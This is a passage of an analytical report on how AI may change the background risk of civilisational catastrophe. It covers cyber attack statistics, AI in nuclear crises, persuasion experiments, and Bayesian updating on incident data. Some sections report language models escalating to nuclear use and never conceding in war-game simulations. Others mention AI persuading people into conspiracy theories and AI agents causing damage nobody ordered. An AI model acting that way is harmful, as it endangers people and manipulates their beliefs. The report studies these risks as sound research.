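Losses vary too much for a short series to show a trend. New Zealand's NCSC put direct losses at 12.4 million New Zealand dollars in the third quarter of 2025, up 118 per cent on the quarter before (*Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025*). They fell by 75 per cent to 3.2 million in the fourth quarter (*Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025*). The number of incidents with a loss fell by only 15 per cent, so most of the drop came from smaller losses. A single attack can also change a national total substantially. The law firm Slaughter and May cites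 an estimate that one attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer cost more than £300 million.

Losses from cyber attacks can rise because attacks improve or because people use computers more. Dividing losses by the amount of online activity separates the two. If losses rise by 10 per cent while online transactions rise by 20 per cent, the loss per transaction falls by about 8 per cent, which would suggest that defenders are gaining on attackers. Background risk could still rise, because society would depend more on systems that can fail. Insurers can make a similar adjustment by measuring claims per policy, since they know how many customers they cover.

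Three attacks on governments in late 2026, all linked to AI by officials, provide some evidence on outages. The European Commission detected one on 22 October and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November, four weeks later. Canada discovered a breach in its export permit system on 25 November and restored the system after three days, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Britain's welfare department took online services down after an attack on 26 November, and they were still down on 1 December. Pension and benefit payments continued, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. The length of these outages partly reflects caution, and it cannot show a trend without comparable figures from before attackers had AI.

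The British government's counts of serious attacks cover a longer period, but they have moved in both directions.

| Year ending in August | Attacks reported to the NCSC | Incidents needing its support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The first two rows come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*, and the last from ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The fall from 204 to 80 is too large to be due to chance if the incidents were independent. It could reflect better defences, different targets or a change in how officials classified incidents. Whatever the reason, the figures are evidence that AI had not caused a surge in the most serious attacks on Britain by August 2026.

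This may have changed since then. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at lower cost. The next annual count will be a better test. Counting only AI-assisted attacks would be a poor test, because victims often cannot tell what tools an attacker used, and the number would rise if nearly all attackers adopted AI, even if they did no more harm.

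### How a cyber attack could lead to a civilisational catastrophe

Cyber attacks can already do physical harm. Hackers who targeted software used by European supermarkets made refrigerators at British meat suppliers warm up overnight, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). A failed attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025 could have left 500,000 people without electricity. Britain and EU countries blamed Russia's security service, Folha de Pernambuco reports.

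These harms are far smaller than a civilisational catastrophe. The lower benchmark of about 800 million deaths is 1,600 times the number of Poles who might have lost power. Malicious cyber activity costs British organisations nearly $20 billion a year, roughly 0.5 per cent of national output, while Bostrom's threshold is a lasting fall of more than half in world output. To kill about 800 million people directly, an attack would probably have to disable power, water or food supplies in many countries for months and prevent engineers from restoring them by hand.

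Few attackers have a reason to do this, because states depend on the world economy and criminals need victims who can still pay. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75 per cent were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

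However, attacks can spread further than the attackers intend. In 2017, Russian military hackers aimed a self-copying program called NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread worldwide and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate. The reasons that states and criminals hold back may not restrain an AI agent that causes damage as a side effect of its task.

In the illustrative table of shocks, widespread failures of power or communications contribute only 0.01 percentage points to background risk. Suppose cyber attacks cause half of those failures. If AI tripled the number of successful attacks, the contribution would rise to 0.02 points. If AI-assisted repair halved the number instead, the contribution would fall to 0.0075 points. Background risk would stay close to 0.20 per cent a year in both cases.

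A change in severity could matter much more. As in the CrowdStrike example, background risk would rise to 0.29 per cent if ten times as many failures grew into a catastrophe. The outages of 2025 and 2026 show no such change. Evidence that AI could keep power grids down in several countries at once would therefore raise the estimate far more than evidence of another rise in data theft or fraud.

Cyber attacks could also make other shocks more likely or more dangerous, for example by disabling hospitals during an epidemic or by leading a nuclear-armed government to believe that its missiles were under attack. In the illustrative table, raising the rate of great-power wars from 1 to 1.1 per cent a year adds as much to background risk as doubling the rate of widespread outages. A small increase in the chance of war could therefore add more to background risk than a large increase in cyber attacks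 adds directly.

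## How to judge the effect on war and on public decision-making

Whether a shock grows into a catastrophe depends partly on what people decide after it begins. A government can treat a missile warning as an error or as an attack, and people can accept or refuse a vaccine during an epidemic. AI could make such decisions better or worse. Its effect is hard to measure because serious crises are rare and nobody can repeat one with and without AI.

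### How AI could turn a crisis into a war

The yearly rate of great-power war is the rate of serious crises multiplied by the chance that a crisis leads to war. The illustrative table of shocks used a rate of 1 per cent a year, which could mean one crisis every ten years and a 10 per cent chance of war in each. In the same table, each war had a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If AI raised the chance of war in each crisis from 10 to 12 per cent, background risk would rise by 0.02 percentage points, from 0.20 to 0.22 per cent a year. In the earlier calculation, AI that helped beginners make known viruses added at most 0.013 points, so even a small effect on war could matter more.

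AI could leave leaders less time to decide. Armed forces want it partly because it lets them act faster than an enemy. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a government fearing a very rapid defeat may adopt riskier nuclear rules, such as planning to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, or letting local commanders decide whether to launch. But AI could also give leaders more time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and software that recognised a launch sooner would leave more of those minutes for checking whether the warning was real.

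Warning and targeting systems could also make mistakes that people fail to catch. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Software that learns to recognise attacks would have to train on simulated ones, and an enemy might hack or deceive it. An officer who trusted the software too much might not question it as Petrov did. Horowitz cites experiments in which people did a monitoring task worse with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than with no aid. They overlooked events that the aid had missed, and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

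A more accurate warning system could be more dangerous if officers believe a larger share of its false alarms. Suppose a system gives ten false alarms in a century, and officers believe one in twenty. The expected number of believed false alarms is 0.5. If AI reduces the false alarms to two but officers believe half of them, the expected number doubles to 1. A test of such a system therefore has to measure how often the officers using it are wrong, as well as how often the software is.

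Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, gives reasons to expect armed forces to avoid this outcome. They want weapons that work, test them strictly, and dislike giving up control over nuclear weapons. Tired or frightened people also make mistakes that software might prevent. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. If he is right, the danger from excessive trust should fall as users gain experience.

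Zwetsloot and Dafoe raised a third danger, that a government might escalate first because it fears losing its hidden nuclear forces. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers, and undersea sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters. However, an attacker would have to find nearly all of them at once. If a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 50 is only about 8 per cent. Even at 99 per cent for each, it is about 61 per cent.

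Horowitz adds that launchers may move while the attacker is relaying their positions, and that tracking submarines would need advances in batteries and underwater communication as well as AI. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon make a disarming attack safe for the attacker, but weaker reasons to expect governments to stay calm, because one that fears such an attack may put its missiles on high alert long before anyone can find them.

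Governments could also fear a rival's lead in AI itself. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reshape the balance of power. A government that believes a rival's lead will soon leave it defenceless has a reason to act while it still can, even if that belief is mistaken. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wants states to deter one another from seeking an AI monopoly by being able to disrupt rival projects, including through cyber attacks on data centres. The threat might discourage a race, but carrying it out could start the war it was meant to prevent. Because the danger depends on what governments believe, military plans that list data centres as targets would be better evidence of it than any test of what AI can do.

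### Crisis simulations with language models

Researchers have looked for more direct evidence by letting language models play the leaders of rival countries. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight AI-controlled nations over 14 turns. On each turn, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating trade agreements to launching a nuclear attack. Five models each played three scenarios ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

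No model produced a statistically significant reduction in tensions over any scenario, and all of them tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7 per cent. In one case, the reason given in that version's output was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete.

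Payne (2026) used newer models and a more detailed game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each game, two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers disputed territory, resources or the survival of a government. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

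At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear step, such as issuing a threat or using a weapon, the other became less aggressive only 25 per cent of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum.

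GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. The games with a time limit also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause of the difference. The result still matters for testing AI military advisers, because a model that seems cautious in one kind of crisis may be aggressive in another.

These games are weak evidence about what governments would do. Under Payne's rules, the side that escalates more gains territory, and a side wins outright once it has gained enough. A player can therefore do well by using nuclear weapons, and it doesn't have to face voters, allies or the deaths of its own people. Twenty-one games among three models are also a small sample, and Payne expects newer models to replace these soon. Above all, no government has proposed to let a language model decide on nuclear war.

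Comparing models with people would be more informative. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts facing the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. But a real crisis would probably involve people advised by models. Researchers could randomly give some teams of officials an AI adviser in a crisis exercise and compare their choices with those of teams without one.

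The table sets out how the results of these games could lead to a higher chance of catastrophe.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Models escalate in simulated crises | Good, though results vary with the model and the rules |
| Models give similar advice in real crises | None published |
| Leaders or officers follow the advice | Some, from experiments on automated aids |
| The other government escalates too | A few historical crises, which point both ways |
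| The war becomes a civilisational catastrophe | Expert judgement and disputed models of nuclear war |

### What could steady a crisis

The hopeful case also depends on several steps. AI would have to detect a launch or a false alarm sooner, the time saved would have to reach leaders, and they would have to use it to check the warning instead of preparing to attack. Petrov's decision shows that a person who doubts a warning can prevent a mistake. There is no public evidence for the other steps, and Horowitz concludes that we can't yet decide empirically between the hopeful case and the pessimistic one.

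Horowitz predicts that governments will take more risks with AI if they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. Those confident in their forces have little reason to hand important tasks to unreliable software. Russia, by contrast, has described an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, and Horowitz thinks North Korea or Pakistan might also find automation tempting. Autocrats may also want it because machines, unlike soldiers, can't refuse orders. If he is right, secure submarines and arms control would reduce the danger from AI by making governments more confident that their forces would survive, even if the arms control agreements didn't cover AI.

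The risk also depends on how governments introduce AI. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review for military and nuclear-related systems, records that investigators can audit, and tests of how people use the systems. These tests are particularly important for warning systems, where the danger comes partly from officers trusting the systems too much.

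In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons (Ford 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*). Britain and France have made similar statements. The US-China agreement does not stop an AI system from producing the warning or the list of options a leader relies on. Governments may also be tempted to break it, because survey experiments cited by Payne suggest that a nuclear threat can be more believable when backed by an automated system.

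Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Xi and President Trump, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

An incident channel addresses a weakness that Payne built into his game, where a player could see that its rival had escalated but not that the escalation was accidental. Horowitz proposes something similar, modelled on a Cold War agreement to prevent dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. He thinks that agreement mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. He argues that a version for AI could help build trust, because a government would otherwise struggle to show that a software failure was an accident. He expects it to work best in peacetime.

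AI seems slightly more likely to raise the risk of war than to lower it over the next few years, because people tend to trust it too much early on and agreements are still narrow. This judgement is only about direction, since none of the evidence can show whether the chance of war in a crisis has changed by a twentieth or by half.

### How persuasive AI is

In a democracy, leaders' choices in an emergency depend partly on what the public believes and will accept. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

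In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI model or a person trying to persuade them. Afterwards they rated their agreement again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

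| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points | Unrestricted AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

The last two rows come from a second experiment, in which 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them. They still lost, but the AI's lead disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information, not from unusual psychological insight. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises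 earlier experiments in which the amount of factual content also mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to the individual.

AI also influenced what people did. In another experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This is strong evidence that AI can persuade people who agree to a written conversation, but weaker evidence about its effect on elections, where most people ignore most messages.

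Suppose a campaign gets 5 per cent of voters to have a conversation like those in the first experiment, and AI moves each by 12.9 points, as it did there. Average opinion shifts by about 0.65 points. If an opposing campaign reaches 4 per cent with an equally good model, the net shift is about 0.13 points. The danger is therefore greatest when one side has much better access to AI or to the public, as a government that controls the media might.

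### Correcting beliefs, finding agreement and forecasting

The same ability can make people better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was undiminished two months later. A fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

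Those results depend on what the model has been told to do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories. So a public health agency and a hostile government could use similar systems for opposite purposes, and the overall effect on the accuracy of people's beliefs depends on which of them reaches more people.

AI may also help groups to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had small groups in Britain discuss divisive political questions. Each participant wrote down an opinion, and an AI mediator drafted a statement for the whole group and revised it after they criticised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. However,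 the human mediators were not professional negotiators, and participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas rival parties or governments in a crisis usually do.

Better forecasts could give officials more warning of a shock. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues combined the predictions of twelve models on 31 questions about future events. The combined predictions were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from those of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. But in October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best model it had tested, with an average error score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better).

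Accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to a new kind of weapon or a war between nuclear powers, for which there are few precedents. Leaders also ignore good forecasts, as Stalin did when he dismissed many warnings of the German invasion in 1941. Models from different companies tend to make the same forecasting errors, so if every government consulted similar models, all the governments could miss the same danger.

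All four results need further steps before they affect the chance of catastrophe.

| Step | Persuasion | Correcting beliefs | Mediation | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has the effect in an experiment | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Good evidence | Good evidence, though superforecasters were ahead in 2025 |
| The effect lasts or changes behaviour | Some: donations | Some: two months | Little | Little evidence that officials act on the forecasts |
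| It reaches enough people, or the right ones, in an emergency | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| A shock becomes more or less likely to grow | Untested; could go either way | Untested; probably less likely | Untested; probably less likely | Untested; probably less likely |

Small changes in belief could still matter when a society is close to a threshold. Suppose each person infected with a disease would pass it to four others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine prevents all infection. If 70 per cent of people accept the vaccine, each case leads to 1.2 more and the epidemic grows. If 76 per cent accept it, each case leads to 0.96 more and the epidemic shrinks. To raise acceptance from 70 to 76 per cent, officials would need to persuade one in five of those who had refused. A hostile campaign could reverse that by putting off about one in thirteen of those who had accepted.

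In the illustrative table, the chance of a severe epidemic starting is 2 per cent a year, and each one has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophe. Background risk would fall by 0.01 percentage points if AI-assisted public information lowered that second figure to 1.5 per cent, and rise by the same amount if AI-assisted disinformation raised it to 2.5 per cent. A trial during an ordinary vaccination campaign could begin to show which is more likely. It would measure how many people get vaccinated after talking to an AI while other AI systems are arguing against the vaccine.

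## What counts as evidence, and how much it should change the estimate

A finding supports the claim that AI raises background risk only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A finding with a ratio of 1 gives no reason to change the estimate, however alarming it is.

### Two examples of the likelihood ratio

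To update a belief, express it as odds and multiply:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks annual hazard rates of 0.2 and 0.4 per cent are equally likely, and ten years then pass without a catastrophe. The chance of that is 98.0 per cent at the lower rate and 96.1 per cent at the higher one, a ratio of 0.98, so the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50 to 49.5 per cent. It would take about 1,150 years without a catastrophe to make the lower rate ten times as likely as the higher one. A catastrophe in any given year is twice as probable at the higher rate, so observing one would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50 to only 67 per cent.

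Frequent events are much more informative. Suppose that outages affecting several essential services at once are a leading indicator, and that an analyst expects 10 a year if AI has left background risk unchanged and 20 if AI has doubled it. If the outages are independent, the probability of seeing k of them when the expected number is λ is:

λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

After a year with 18 outages, the likelihood ratio is (20/10)^18 × e^(−10), or about 12 to 1 in favour of the doubling. This raises the probability of a doubling from 50 per cent to about 92 per cent.

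That result assumes that the outages are independent. If each underlying fault causes three outages, the 18 outages come from only six faults, and the ratio falls to 2.3. The result also assumes that the indicator tracks the risk of catastrophe. Suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that it does, and that otherwise 10 and 20 outages a year are equally likely whatever the background risk. Even with independent outages, the ratio is then about 2.5, which raises an initial probability of 50 per cent to 71 per cent.

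People who accept the same ratio can also disagree because they started from different estimates. A ratio of 12 raises an estimate of 1 per cent to only 11 per cent. The philosopher David Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert, in *David Thorstad*, that he does not think existential risk is very high and that the most speculative views about it lack a good evidential basis. Someone who starts from that position needs, and can reasonably ask for, several independent findings of this strength.

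### Why survival is weak evidence

The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear attack. If an event hasn't happened in n years, a standard rule of thumb puts its yearly rate below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, which here means below about 3.7 per cent. 80,000 Hours lists eight estimates of this risk, all below that limit, so the record barely helps to choose between them. The record for widely used AI is far shorter, and four years without a catastrophe since the release of ChatGPT show only that the yearly risk is probably below 53 per cent.

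A clean record can also mislead people about a danger that is already visible. The supersonic airliner Concorde had no fatal accidents until July 2000. It had made so few flights that one crash turned it from statistically the safest airliner into the most dangerous. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* breaks the accident into four steps: a tyre burst, it ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could have seen the danger from the first two steps before the other two happened.

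Another problem is that nobody is left to record the worst outcomes. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. In their example, a supervolcano has an even chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors looking back would expect to find an eruption in about one period in 11, which understates the true rate by a factor of 5.5. Tegmark and Bostrom similarly note in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that any observers must find that their own species has survived so far.

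Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half the evidence. If the true rate of eruptions were high, survivors would indeed find unusually few, but there would probably be no survivors. He argues that the two effects cancel, so the observed rate is a fair estimate of the true one.

For example, suppose a record covers 11 periods with one eruption, which humanity survived. This record is about 72 times as probable if the true rate is one eruption in 11 periods as if it is one in two. Both probabilities include the 10 per cent chance of surviving the eruption, so it cancels out of the ratio. A Martian studying Earth's geology would reach the same answer, even though its existence never depended on the volcano.

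Thomas expects controversy over his assumption that people should reason about chances in the usual way even when the outcome affects how many observers exist. His argument is still persuasive, and it means that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to correct their estimate of natural extinction risk for this effect on observers. The dispute matters less for background risk, because most civilisational catastrophes would leave survivors to record them. Survival since 1945 is weak evidence mainly because 81 years is a short time.

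### Kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

The table ranks evidence by how directly it bears on the rate of serious shocks or on the chance that they grow.

| Kind of evidence | Strength | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome data adjusted for exposure | Strongest, because it measures real harm | Taking a rise in use for a rise in danger |
| Near misses | Strong where people report them reliably | Guessing the chance of the last step |
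| Controlled trials | Strong on cause and effect, but for one task | Too few participants, or outdated models |
| Capability tests | Good on what a model can do, weak on harm | Assuming that people will use the ability |
| Conditional forecasts | Fairly weak, but they isolate AI's effect | Imagining other changes along with the one specified |
| Expert surveys | Weak | Small, unrepresentative groups |
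| Insurance prices | Weak for catastrophes, better for ordinary losses | Overlooking what the policy excludes |
| Historical analogy | Weakest | Choosing the precedent that suits the conclusion |

Even the strongest evidence usually concerns harms far smaller than a catastrophe. A precise figure for small outages may deserve less weight than a rough one for failures across several countries.

Near misses are stronger evidence than trials because they happen in real organisations under real pressure. Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. A near miss is like a coin that teeters on its edge before landing on tails, which is more of a warning than a coin that falls flat. He estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk between 1955 and 2021, and that the present risk of a major nuclear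 war is around 1 per cent a year.

The final step is the weakness of this method. One Soviet submarine captain reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo during the crisis, and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks a 25 per cent chance of use would not be unreasonable, since one of the two officers wanted to fire, but two people are too small a sample for a precise estimate. Bennett points out that governments also have strong reasons to hide nuclear close calls. A rise in reported near misses may therefore mean only that people have become more candid. Aviation reduces this problem with a well-established confidential reporting system, which AI developers could copy.

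Trials are better than near misses at showing that AI caused a difference, but small trials should change an estimate only a little. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, about as many beginners finished the core tasks with AI as without it. That result is about 2.6 times as likely under the best-fitting version of "no effect" as under the best-fitting version of "AI doubles the success rate". Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the trial should now give a 28 per cent chance that models from mid-2025 double beginners' success rate.

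Capability test results often have likelihood ratios close to 1. If a new model has a 95 per cent chance of passing a test in a world where AI makes attacks more common, and a 90 per cent chance in a world where defenders keep up, a pass has a ratio of only 1.06. A failure is more informative, because its probability is 5 per cent in the first world and 10 per cent in the second, a ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of the safer world.

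### Incident counts that rise because use rises

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that a separate OECD monitor reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026. That is about 14 times the database's monthly average for 2025, so a count depends heavily on what its compilers include.

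*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that such counts mix three things:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share of harms reported

The database's count rose by 55 per cent. If use doubled over the same period and the share of harms reported stayed the same, harm per unit of use fell by about 22 per cent. If use doubled but the share of harms reported fell by a quarter, harm per unit of use rose by about 4 per cent. The same increase in the count could therefore mean that AI became safer or slightly more dangerous.

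The share of AI incidents that gets reported can rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that public attention increases reporting, while journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. It finds that incidents have declined relative to use, but its index relies partly on companies' own disclosures, which change with their detection methods. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built from media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

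Self-driving cars provide a check on these databases, because California requires companies to report to its motor vehicle department. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows methods from epidemic surveillance, adjusting counts for use, late reports and public attention. It found that judgements of whether the problem was growing or receding based on the incident database alone barely matched those based on the mandatory reports, with agreement of 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also found that experts reading the same data spotted changes that the statistics missed.

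Cars also have an obvious unit of exposure, the mile. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* contrasts cars with deepfakes (realistic fabricated images and recordings). There is no agreement on whether to divide deepfake incidents by the number of files made, the number of people who see them or something else.

Even a properly adjusted rate may not isolate AI as the cause. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a check called the E-value. If heavy users of AI suffer harm at R times the rate of other organisations, a hidden difference between the two groups could explain the whole gap only if its links with both AI use and harm were at least this strong:

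R + √(R × (R − 1))

For a doubling of risk, the E-value is about 3.4. An analyst can ask whether any plausible difference, such as size or outdated equipment, makes both heavy AI use and serious failures about 3.4 times as likely.

### How accurate forecasters have been about AI

Without outcome data, estimates rest on judgement. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that expert opinion is often all there is for some nuclear risks, and that analysts need to allow for the experts' biases. The 2022 forecasting tournament now partly tests such opinion, because 38 of its 172 questions have known answers.

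*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, a report from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows that both superforecasters and specialists underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the actual results on three language and mathematics benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while specialists had given 24.6 per cent. For AI reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3 per cent and specialists 8.6 per cent.

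Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. In the laboratory trial, experts also greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest caution about raising every forecast just because AI has beaten expectations on tests. People may underestimate what a model can answer and overestimate how quickly those answers change what happens in a laboratory or factory.

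Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the existing trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which favours such rules. Group medians were considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no better than extending the trend. Short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk, so picking the most accurate short-range forecasters would not show whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust.

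Survey answers can also be hard to reconcile. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that specialists in biological risk put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1 per cent, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. Yet the two groups expected similar numbers of deadly laboratory leaks, and the specialists expected fewer biological attacks that kill over 100,000 people. The specialists may have had other routes to extinction in mind, or they may not have connected the two sets of answers. Only seven of them completed the final survey.

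### What insurance prices could show

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to be careful that survey respondents lack. Suppose a policy that pays £1 million after a major AI failure costs £2,000 a year, and the insurer needs 40 per cent of that for costs and profit. The price implies a yearly chance of about 0.12 per cent. If the price doubled while the cover and the 40 per cent share stayed the same, the insurer would probably think the risk had doubled.

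But insurance prices also rise when insurers run short of capital, and policies leave out some of the largest dangers. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required many cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states. No insurer could pay out after a worldwide collapse, so even an accurate price would contain almost no information about the risk of one. Premiums for week-long outages could still be a useful leading indicator if the cover stayed the same.

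### Indicators to watch

Each indicator in the table would bear on either the rate of shocks or the chance that they grow.

| Indicator | What would support the claim | What would count against it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported AI incidents | Harm per unit of use rises | Harm per unit of use falls | The count rises only because use rises |
| Harmful actions by AI agents that nobody ordered | More per million hours of use, with worse effects | Fewer, despite wider permissions | Companies start or stop disclosing them |
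| Services that fail in the same outage | More services fail together, and for longer | Failures stay within one service | One huge outage dominates the figures |
| Laboratory trials with current models | AI users finish far more often | Large trials find little difference | Participants differ from likely attackers |
| Serious cyber attacks per connected system | The rate rises after defenders adopt AI | The rate falls | Victims hide attacks, or officials reclassify them |
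| Mistakes by officers in missile-warning drills | Officers believe more false alarms with AI | They catch more of them | People are more careful in a drill |
| Recovery from epidemics and disasters | Recovery slows where reliance on AI is greatest | Recovery gets faster | One disaster is worse than another |

Changes in several rows would be stronger evidence than a change in one, but only if the changes do not share a cause. For example, a single faulty AI provider could worsen the first three rows at once.

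### Combining findings without counting twice

The same catastrophe can appear under several headings. The National Academies' study lists seven types of route to nuclear war, including accidents and misinformation, and warns that they overlap. An analyst can find the overlaps by drawing each route as a chain of steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws such chains from the first hazard to the final harm for six risks, including cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and geopolitical conflict.

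Suppose AI adds 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk through war, 0.01 through epidemics and 0.01 through cyber attacks (these figures are invented). If half of the cyber figure comes from wars that begin with a cyber attack, and the war figure already includes them, the total is 0.035 points rather than 0.04. If the overlap is unknown, the total lies between the largest single figure and the sum, here 0.02 to 0.04 points.

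Adding effects separately can also give too low a total when AI affects both factors for the same shock. In the illustrative table, severe epidemics contribute 0.04 percentage points to background risk. If AI made them 50% more frequent and each one 50% more likely to grow, their contribution would rise to 0.09 points. Adding the two effects separately would give only 0.08.

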